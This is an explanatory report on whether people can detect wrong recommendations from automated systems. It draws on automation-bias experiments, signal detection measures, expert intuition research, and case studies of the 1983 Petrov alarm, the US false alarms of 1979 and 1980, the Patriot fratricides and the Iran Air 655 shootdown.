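# Can humans sense when machine recommendations are wrong? Intuition, time pressure, emotion and automatic error detection

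## What it means to sense that a machine is wrong

In this report, a recommendation is any output from an automated system that a person may accept or reject, such as an engine fire warning on a cockpit display, a program's suggested diagnosis or drug dose, or a statistical model's risk score for a family. Rejecting a recommendation is called an override. An override is correct if the recommendation was wrong, and a false objection if the recommendation was right.

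Lawmakers count on people to override incorrect machine recommendations. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to guard against the risks that remain after technical safeguards (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Article 26 requires hospitals and other users of these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

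Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The results are hard to interpret without deciding what counts as "noticing" an error and how to score it.

### Feeling, checking and overriding

Suppose a program recommends a dose that is ten times too high. The nurse who is about to give it may sense at once that the number looks wrong. This is intuition, a quick judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, without deliberate steps. If the number looks ordinary to her, she may still find the mistake through an explicit check, by comparing the dose with the patient's weight and the drug's usual range. In either case, she overrides the program only if she then refuses to give the dose.

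People can reject a wrong recommendation without sensing that it is wrong. A pilot who routinely compares every alarm with the gauges will catch a false alarm without any hunch. Somebody who dislikes computers will reject some wrong recommendations without noticing anything wrong with them. Psychologists call this kind of blanket rejection algorithm aversion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even though the algorithm did better than human judgement.

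Jovchevski and colleagues mainly discuss the reverse problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. They call the bias weak when a person doesn't consult contrary evidence that is easily available, and strong when the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, a nurse with the weak form doesn't look up the usual range for a dose, while a nurse with the strong form looks it up, sees that the recommended dose exceeds it, and decides that the program must have information she lacks. A less clear case is a nurse who looks at the range without taking it in. In all three cases the patient gets the dose, so a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would show no difference.

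The difference affects which remedies will work. Better training in pharmacology might help a nurse to whom the dose looked ordinary, but it would not help one who saw the error and had no authority to stop the order. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Among the conditions it lists for an effective overseer are "epistemic access", which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it, and "causal power", which is the ability to change what happens.

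### Sensitivity, response bias and the base rate

A person who rejects 80% of wrong recommendations sounds like a good safeguard, until it turns out that she also rejects 80% of the right ones. Any fair score therefore needs both rates. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from background noise, combines them into a single measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(rate of rejecting wrong advice) − z(rate of rejecting right advice)

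The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the person some impression of wrongness, that its strength varies from case to case, and that wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average than correct ones. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages. If d′ is zero, the person does no better than chance.

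She also needs a threshold for how wrong a recommendation must seem before she objects. This threshold reflects her response bias, which is her general readiness to accept or reject recommendations whatever their quality. A common measure of response bias is c = −½ × (the sum of the same two z values), which is positive if she leans towards accepting and negative if she leans towards rejecting. Her threshold can move while her sensitivity stays the same, for instance when a manager scolds her for holding up the work.

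The third quantity is the base rate, the share of all recommendations that are wrong, and its effect is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a person rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1, which is good discrimination. She correctly overrides 8 recommendations but also objects to 99 of the 990 right ones, so only about 7% of her objections are justified. The first row of the table gives this case, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

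| Case | Wrong per 1,000 | Rejects wrong | Rejects right | d′ | Correct overrides | False objections | Objections justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 10 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Same sensitivity, readier to accept | 10 | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 5 | 17 | 23% |
| First person, more frequent errors | 200 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 | 495 | 1% |

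A supervisor who saw only the first person's 107 objections, 7% of them justified, might well conclude that her judgement was worthless and tell her to stop objecting. She could raise that share to 23% by objecting less, but she would miss five errors instead of two. In an experiment where one recommendation in five was wrong, two in three of her objections would be justified. That figure would badly mislead an employer whose system errs once in a hundred times.

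You can't calculate d′ from a single incident, such as a Soviet officer's correct decision to disbelieve a missile alarm in 1983, because the measure requires many correct and many wrong recommendations. A person's d′ also isn't fixed, because it depends on what she can see and whether she looks.

### What experts recognise

Research on naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced professionals at work, gives good grounds for expecting people to sense errors. Its best-known figure is the psychologist Gary Klein. In 2009 he wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. The article traces the tradition back to studies of chess masters, who by one estimate can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board and so see a promising move without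 working through the alternatives.

Klein and two colleagues looked for something similar in commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. Under time pressure, a commander usually thought of only one option, not the two they had expected him to compare. He recognised the kind of fire he was facing, and a plausible course of action came to mind with it. He then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw he modified it, and if he couldn't easily do that he went on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It combines fast recognition with deliberate mental rehearsal.

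Either part could in principle expose a bad recommendation. A commander who knows how flames spread through a building also knows what he should be seeing, and he can notice when it is missing. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an anomalous situation as one of the marks of real expertise. Someone who rehearses his own ideas before acting could also rehearse a machine's, but the firefighting research didn't involve machines, so it doesn't show that he would.

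In the most striking example in their article, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers then took them through particular incidents in detail and identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature at the time, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to build a training programme. A feeling that someone can't explain may therefore still be based on real cues.

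Researchers in this tradition mostly identify experts by peer judgement and a history of success, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge, and seldom by counting hits and errors. The account of the neonatal nurses describes them catching infections early but omits how often they worried about a healthy infant. That false-alarm rate is one of the two rates needed to calculate d′.

### How people stop looking

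The other tradition began in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied how pilots' vigilance changes when a computer does the monitoring. Their paper *Automation Bias* (1998) describes people who use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

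Their best-known experiment put professional pilots in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing for the flights, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. During one flight, the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

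The pilots' questionnaire answers show that they knew the right policy, but they didn't follow it. This counts against the defence that a fire is so dangerous that a low threshold for action makes sense.

Some of the pilots also remembered evidence that had never existed. Mosier, the experiment's first author, recalls in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) that pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. She calls this phantom memory. It complicates the study of real incidents, because investigators often learn what an operator noticed by asking the operator afterwards.

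The fire experiment has no comparison group flying without the alert, so it can't show how much of the error came from the automation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, from 1992, that comes closer. In it, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, even though their instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, the unaided baseline, 25% made the same mistake.

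*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest numbers, though from students rather than pilots. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short flight trials on a computer, steering with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that indicated when and how to respond to events. They knew that the aid could err and that the gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt a needed response six times and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted six times.

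Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Even so, they made fewer errors in total, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without the aid.

The students rejected about 35% of the wrong directives and failed to respond correctly to about 6% of the 88 events on which the aid was right. If every such failure counts as a rejection (some were surely slips), a rough estimate of their sensitivity (d′) is 1.2 and of their bias (c) is +1. They were therefore better than chance at telling wrong directives from right ones, but leaned heavily towards accepting. Because accurate gauges were on the same screen, a student who always checked them could have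 scored almost perfectly. The low d′ therefore probably reflects how seldom the students checked the gauges more than how well they could judge.

The students' general distrust of the aid did not stop them from following its mistakes. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka then tested remedies with 144 more students, working alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" printed beside every directive made a difference to either kind of error. Students told by their instructors that they must verify directives still followed 3.31 of six wrong ones, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among students told that they could. Explaining automation bias to students lowered the number to 2.59 but did not change omission errors. These results suggest that asking people to check directives explicitly is not a reliable way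 to get them to do it.

Researchers disagree about why people behave like this. Mosier and Skitka argue that people use the computer's message as a short cut to save effort. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, attribute the behaviour to overtrust in the system. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since people who are saving effort need an easier way to check, while people who trust too much need a more accurate picture of the system's failures. The students' low opinion of their aid fits the effort explanation better. But those who believed that the aid made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds, so belief in the machine seems to matter too.

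Mosier argues that a pilot judging a descent through the window can rely on whether it "looks right", but a modern cockpit replaces much of that view with numbers that need analysis and whose meaning depends on the mode the system is in. Her example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The system was in another mode, where a very similar-looking setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft descended at that rate until it hit a mountain. The computer did what the crew had told it to do, so this was not a wrong recommendation, but it shows that even a serious error may give people few cues they could notice intuitively.

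Checking also takes time. In a later study by Mosier's group, pilots who saw conflicting indicators took longer and double-checked more. When the experimenters pressed them to diagnose the problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were right less often.

### When a hunch deserves trust

The firefighters and the pilots were all experienced professionals, so experience alone can't explain why researchers in one tradition find skill and those in the other find error. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

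Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, even if nobody can put them into words, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice with good feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander with years of experience fighting fires has had the chance to learn them. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but can't learn to sense where a share price will go next from public information, because it contains no reliable cues.

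People can even learn the wrong lesson from practice. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients he had singled out and must have made his predictions look accurate.

People may also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a doctor may know patients very well but have little sense of how a particular program fails. Her knowledge of patients helps when the program's error conflicts with something she can see at the bedside. It helps much less when all her information comes through the program, or when the wrong answer is plausible for that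 patient.

People can't tell whether their sense that a machine is wrong is correct by asking themselves how sure they are. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that distinguishes correct intuitions from mistaken ones, and confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. A wrong recommendation will therefore tend to feel right if it fits everything else on the screen.

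The second condition is hard to meet when machines are rarely wrong. The person in the base-rate example sees 1,000 recommendations, of which only ten are wrong. She can learn from the two wrong ones she accepted only if somebody later tells her they were wrong, and from her 99 false objections only if somebody checks whether the advice she rejected was right. Without that feedback, she gets very little practice at recognising a wrong recommendation, even after many years in the job.

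## The Soviet missile alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person correctly disbelieving a machine happened on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow, when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Popular retellings credit his intuition. In NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, for example, he has "a gut feeling that something was off".

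Nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave after the incident became public in the 1990s. The interviews need to be read with some care, because his statements conflict in places and memory can be wrong. Pilots in Mosier's simulator, for example, remembered fire indicators that had never existed.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), watched American missile fields for the light of rocket exhaust. A computer analysed the signals and decided whether to raise an alarm, though the crew could also view the sensor images. Oko had entered service only nine months earlier, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Petrov knew the system well because he had helped to design and install the command centre, according to *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear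 War* (Shuster, 2017). Chatham House adds that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and that he was on shift that night only because a colleague was ill.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a panel on the wall lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable (Korducki, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025). For about 15 seconds the crew were in shock. Petrov told the Associated Press that he then stood up and saw them all looking at him in confusion, "close to panic" (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). Within minutes the siren sounded for a second missile. Three more warnings followed, and the display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

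The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Podvig writes that they also checked the visual picture, which did not confirm a launch. In Chatham House's version, readings from other satellites matched the alarm, and poor weather prevented any visual check. The accounts therefore differ on whether the crew had visual evidence against an attack, since not seeing a launch is evidence only if the missile field was visible.

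Petrov's job was to tell the command post above him whether the warning was genuine, not to decide whether to fire back. Chatham House estimates that he had eight to 15 minutes for checks. He took less than five, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). He then reported that the system was giving false information.

In some retellings, such as *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov keeps the alarm from his superiors. He probably couldn't have done so, since by Podvig's account the computer had already sent it up the chain of command automatically. Petrov relaxed only about 23 minutes later, once the missiles' expected landing time had passed.

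### Petrov's reasons

His main reason came from his training, which had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and assumed that a real one would come from more than one base.

Petrov also doubted the alert because he distrusted the system. The military had rushed Oko into service, and he knew that it had flaws. Accounts often say that he found it suspicious how quickly the alert passed its verification stages. According to Chatham House, his console showed a "3", the highest level of reliability, and he doubted that the system could technically reach that level in the conditions that night. The high reading therefore made him less confident in the alert. Few users know enough about how a machine works to react like that.

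Finally, Petrov noticed that an independent source, the Soviet ground radar, showed no missiles. He trusted radar more than the satellites, but radar could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the warning time from radar at up to 15 minutes, against perhaps 30 from satellites, so a real missile would have taken roughly 15 minutes to appear on radar. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the Americans had attacked.

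The same test applies to his other reasons. Oko would have been just as new and just as flawed in a real attack, so this was a good reason to give any of its alarms less weight, but it could not help him tell a false alarm from a true one. The number of missiles could, because he expected a real attack to look different. However, the number was evidence only against a deliberate first strike, not against an accidental launch or the opening shots of a larger attack.

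Petrov told the Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Sweeney follows this directly with Petrov's remark that people don't start a war with only five missiles. In the longer quotation printed with Forden and colleagues, however, Petrov goes on to say only that he didn't want to make a mistake and that he made a decision. The feeling may have been the mismatch between the screen and his training, noticed before he had put it into words, which would still count as intuition. He could not have learned what a real attack feels like, because nobody had ever seen one, so Kahneman and Klein's condition of practice with feedback was not met there. But he had plenty of practice with the computer's faults. Nobody can now establish whether the feeling came before the reasons or he put the reasons together afterwards.

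He was also much less certain than the legend suggests. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50", and gave Shuster the same odds. But he explained his decision differently in the two interviews, both from 2015. He told Shuster that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war, but told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

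The second explanation describes an attempt to judge whether the alarm was wrong, which is a matter of sensitivity. The first describes response bias. A man who thinks an attack is as likely as not, and reports a false alarm because wrongly confirming an attack would be worse, has chosen which mistake to risk. He may have made an excellent decision without sensing an error.

### Why the system's own checks agreed

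Forden and colleagues reconstructed the cause from the positions of the satellite, the missile fields and the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the United States at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth. Its designers had chosen this view so that sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would pass through a great deal of air, which would absorb most of it before it reached the sensors.

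High clouds sit above much of that air. They normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but around the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight straight toward the satellite. The infrared sensors then detected a flash that resembled a rocket's hot exhaust. As different clouds reflected the sun, the computer counted more launches. Podvig adds that a Soviet commission reportedly blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

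This explains why the equipment check found no fault. The sensors were working and the light was real, but the computer misinterpreted it. A high reliability rating could not correct the error because it was calculated from the same light. The agreement from other satellites that Chatham House describes is harder to explain, because a mirror-like reflection should look very different from another position.

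The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, which provided a second view that Petrov had lacked on the night of the alarm. Its angle on the missile fields was very different, so at least one of the two views would be free of reflections at any moment.

### How much depended on him

Podvig considers it extremely unlikely that the Soviet leadership would have launched its own missiles if Petrov had confirmed the attack, as the usual story claims. Three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre: the command post of the early-warning army, the command post of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have arranged a conference call with the country's leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch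 order but did not order a launch. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leaders would in any case have waited for the radars.

Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command, disagrees about the policy. He writes that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which means firing based on satellite and radar data before any warhead lands. If so, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide, and a mistaken report from Petrov could have been disastrous.

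Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have been used that way. But he points out that the Soviet Union had no radars near American territory, so its leaders would have had very little time to confirm a warning. He adds that its strategy relied on retaliating with whatever missiles survived. His case seems the stronger of the two because it explains why the leaders had little reason to hurry. However, almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, and a written procedure doesn't show how people would have behaved when frightened in the autumn of 1983. Podvig does credit Petrov's report with contributing to the correct assessment, and told Korducki that it took "courage and guts".

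### What one success can show

Petrov correctly judged a single false alarm. An officer who skilfully rejects 90% of false alarms would have had a 90% chance of being right that night, compared with 100% for one who dismisses every alarm out of habit and 50% for one who tosses a coin. A single correct rejection is therefore slightly better evidence of habit than of skill, and it does little to rule out a coin toss.

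Only a real attack could show whether an officer can recognize a false alarm or would dismiss any alarm. No such attack has happened, so nobody knows how often warning officers would reject a true alarm. Petrov's reasoning suggests that he did not dismiss alarms habitually, because an officer who disbelieves a report of five missiles for being too few should take a report of hundreds more seriously, but he was never tested with one.

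The story is also famous for how it ended and how much seemed to depend on one man. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, which would make his judgement rare. Podvig's less famous cases suggest that it was not rare. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real alarm, and the army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

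These cases, too, show only that officers rejected false warnings. Other cases are famous because people acted on a false threat, as when air-defence crews shot down aircraft by mistake in 1988 and 2003. Neither kind of case can show how often people judge warnings correctly, because nobody has counted all the occasions on which they had to judge one.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

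Petrov's best reason for doubting his alarm would have failed on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. That morning, its screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it had the unmistakable signatures of an all-out strike. An officer who judged it by how plausible it looked would have believed it. The display was showing an attack from test software that had somehow fed into the live system. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the alarm ended when the sensors of other warning systems showed no launches.

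In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing zeros with 2s in the messages that NORAD sent to other command centres. At 2.25 on the morning of 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers could check the count against satellite and radar indications on the same boards, which showed no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo to President Carter, that the duty officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

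They acted on it anyway, and within about two minutes bomber crews were starting their engines. After 24 minutes the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, which prompted the Pacific command to launch its airborne command post. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD rejected the displays within minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

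Brown defended the engine starts as a precaution that the command took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. This is a fair point, since a crew can switch off an engine. But in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for the conference, given that everyone already thought the data were wrong. He suggests that the officers needed a checklist option for saying that they didn't trust the display.

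American officers had far more practice than Petrov at evaluating warnings. In 1979 and 1980 they held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about signals from real physical events, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening. Purely electronic errors occurred only two or three times a year. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored".

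## Air-defence crews in 1988 and 2003

Petrov had several minutes to check his alarm, and his job was only to report whether it was genuine. Air-defence crews fire weapons themselves and may have a minute or less to decide. In the spring of 2003, American crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft that they mistook for enemy missiles. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after reporting that it was descending towards them, although the ship's own radar showed it climbing.

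### The Tornado

Patriot detects incoming objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews had no orders to engage aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

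The computer had classified the Tornado partly by its flight path. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The computer also took into account that the Tornado had not identified itself. Military aircraft carry a system called IFF (identification friend or foe), which replies automatically to a coded signal from the ground. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew.

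The Patriot crew challenged the aircraft by IFF before firing and got no reply. But the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of the lack of a reply, so this check added little. The reliability rating on Petrov's alarm had the same weakness.

The crew lacked information that was available elsewhere. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the air traffic around them. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have responded in that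 mode either.

The crew could have waited, and the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any launch. Even so, on 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

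John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the precaution failed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. By his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18 instead.

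US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and concluded it was under attack. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain what caused the mistake.

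The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but nobody rejects the track as false in either one. In Central Command's version, the second battery's report must have looked like independent confirmation, although it came from the same type of system, which could make the same type of mistake.

### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered these shootings alongside Patriot's wider record in the war. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded against at least eight. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

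Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 flights, or about once in 20,000. But those two mistakes made up 18% of its 11 engagements, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

The crews allowed all nine correct engagements, so they made no false objections, at least in engagements with ballistic missiles. They also allowed two wrong ones. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no count of the false tracks they rejected, so their sensitivity is unknown.

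The Defense Science Board blamed three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown. The various American air-defence systems did not share their data well, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". And Patriot was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

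### Hawley on training and trust

Hawley is less hopeful about what operators can do with that control. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

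Hawley had warned the Army about this mode in 1992, after Patriot's apparent success in the first Gulf War had made Army leaders complacent. They then cut crews' training and required less experience. Instructors drilled soldiers in fixed procedures and judged them on completing these correctly, so crews had little practice with ambiguous cases. He concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

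In 2004, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do so reliably. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and an operator who has been watching passively needs time to work out what is happening before intervening sensibly. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would look like.

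The Army changed its training after 2003. It accepted that the system is not always right and began teaching operators how to question a classification, using incidents like those in Iraq. But it did not make the training much longer, and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of Patriot software, similar mistakes occurred, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that operators had learned to recognise the errors they had practised more than errors in general.

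Hawley relies on long observation and did not compare crews with different training, so his evidence can't show how many errors better training would prevent. But he can't be accused of hindsight, because he gave his warning in 1992. He also recognises that crews who distrust the system too much could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war, although Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

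### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight to Dubai was 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

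The U.S. Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), had unusually good evidence because Aegis had recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles struck it. Yet several crew members said it had been descending. One recalled it at 7,800 feet and 445 knots when the system showed about 12,000 feet and 380 knots.

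Their first mistake was to take the airliner for a fighter. On a separate IFF display, an operator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and not adjusted it to follow the airliner. He announced a possible F-14, and most of his colleagues accepted this. The main system recorded only the airliner's ordinary code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used that type of code too.

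Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a violent turn to aim the other threw books and loose equipment around the command centre. One officer saw that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

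Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, but when it did, he held back because it was giving off none of the radar signals expected from a fighter. Then, when it was 12 to 15 miles away, a new report outweighed the officer's hunch that it was a commercial flight. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked aircraft, announced that it was losing altitude.

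Rogers's adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown at once that the aircraft was climbing. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

### Scenario fulfilment

The crew's memories differed so much from the tapes that the investigators sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that the coordinator's error might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that do not fit and misperceives them as fitting. The coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was ignoring warnings and closing on his ship. He worried that his colleagues would forget the aircraft during the gun battle, so he repeated his reports whenever the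 circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that this, together with fatigue, stress and the tension of combat, was the most reasonable explanation. It is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended and had no measurements of how stressed the crew had been or how well they read altitudes on a calm day. Experiments that vary threat or deadlines while keeping the task the same can better separate these causes. Some crew members may also have misremembered what they saw, as the pilots did in Mosier's simulator. Three others supported the coordinator's account, but it is unclear whether they reached it independently.

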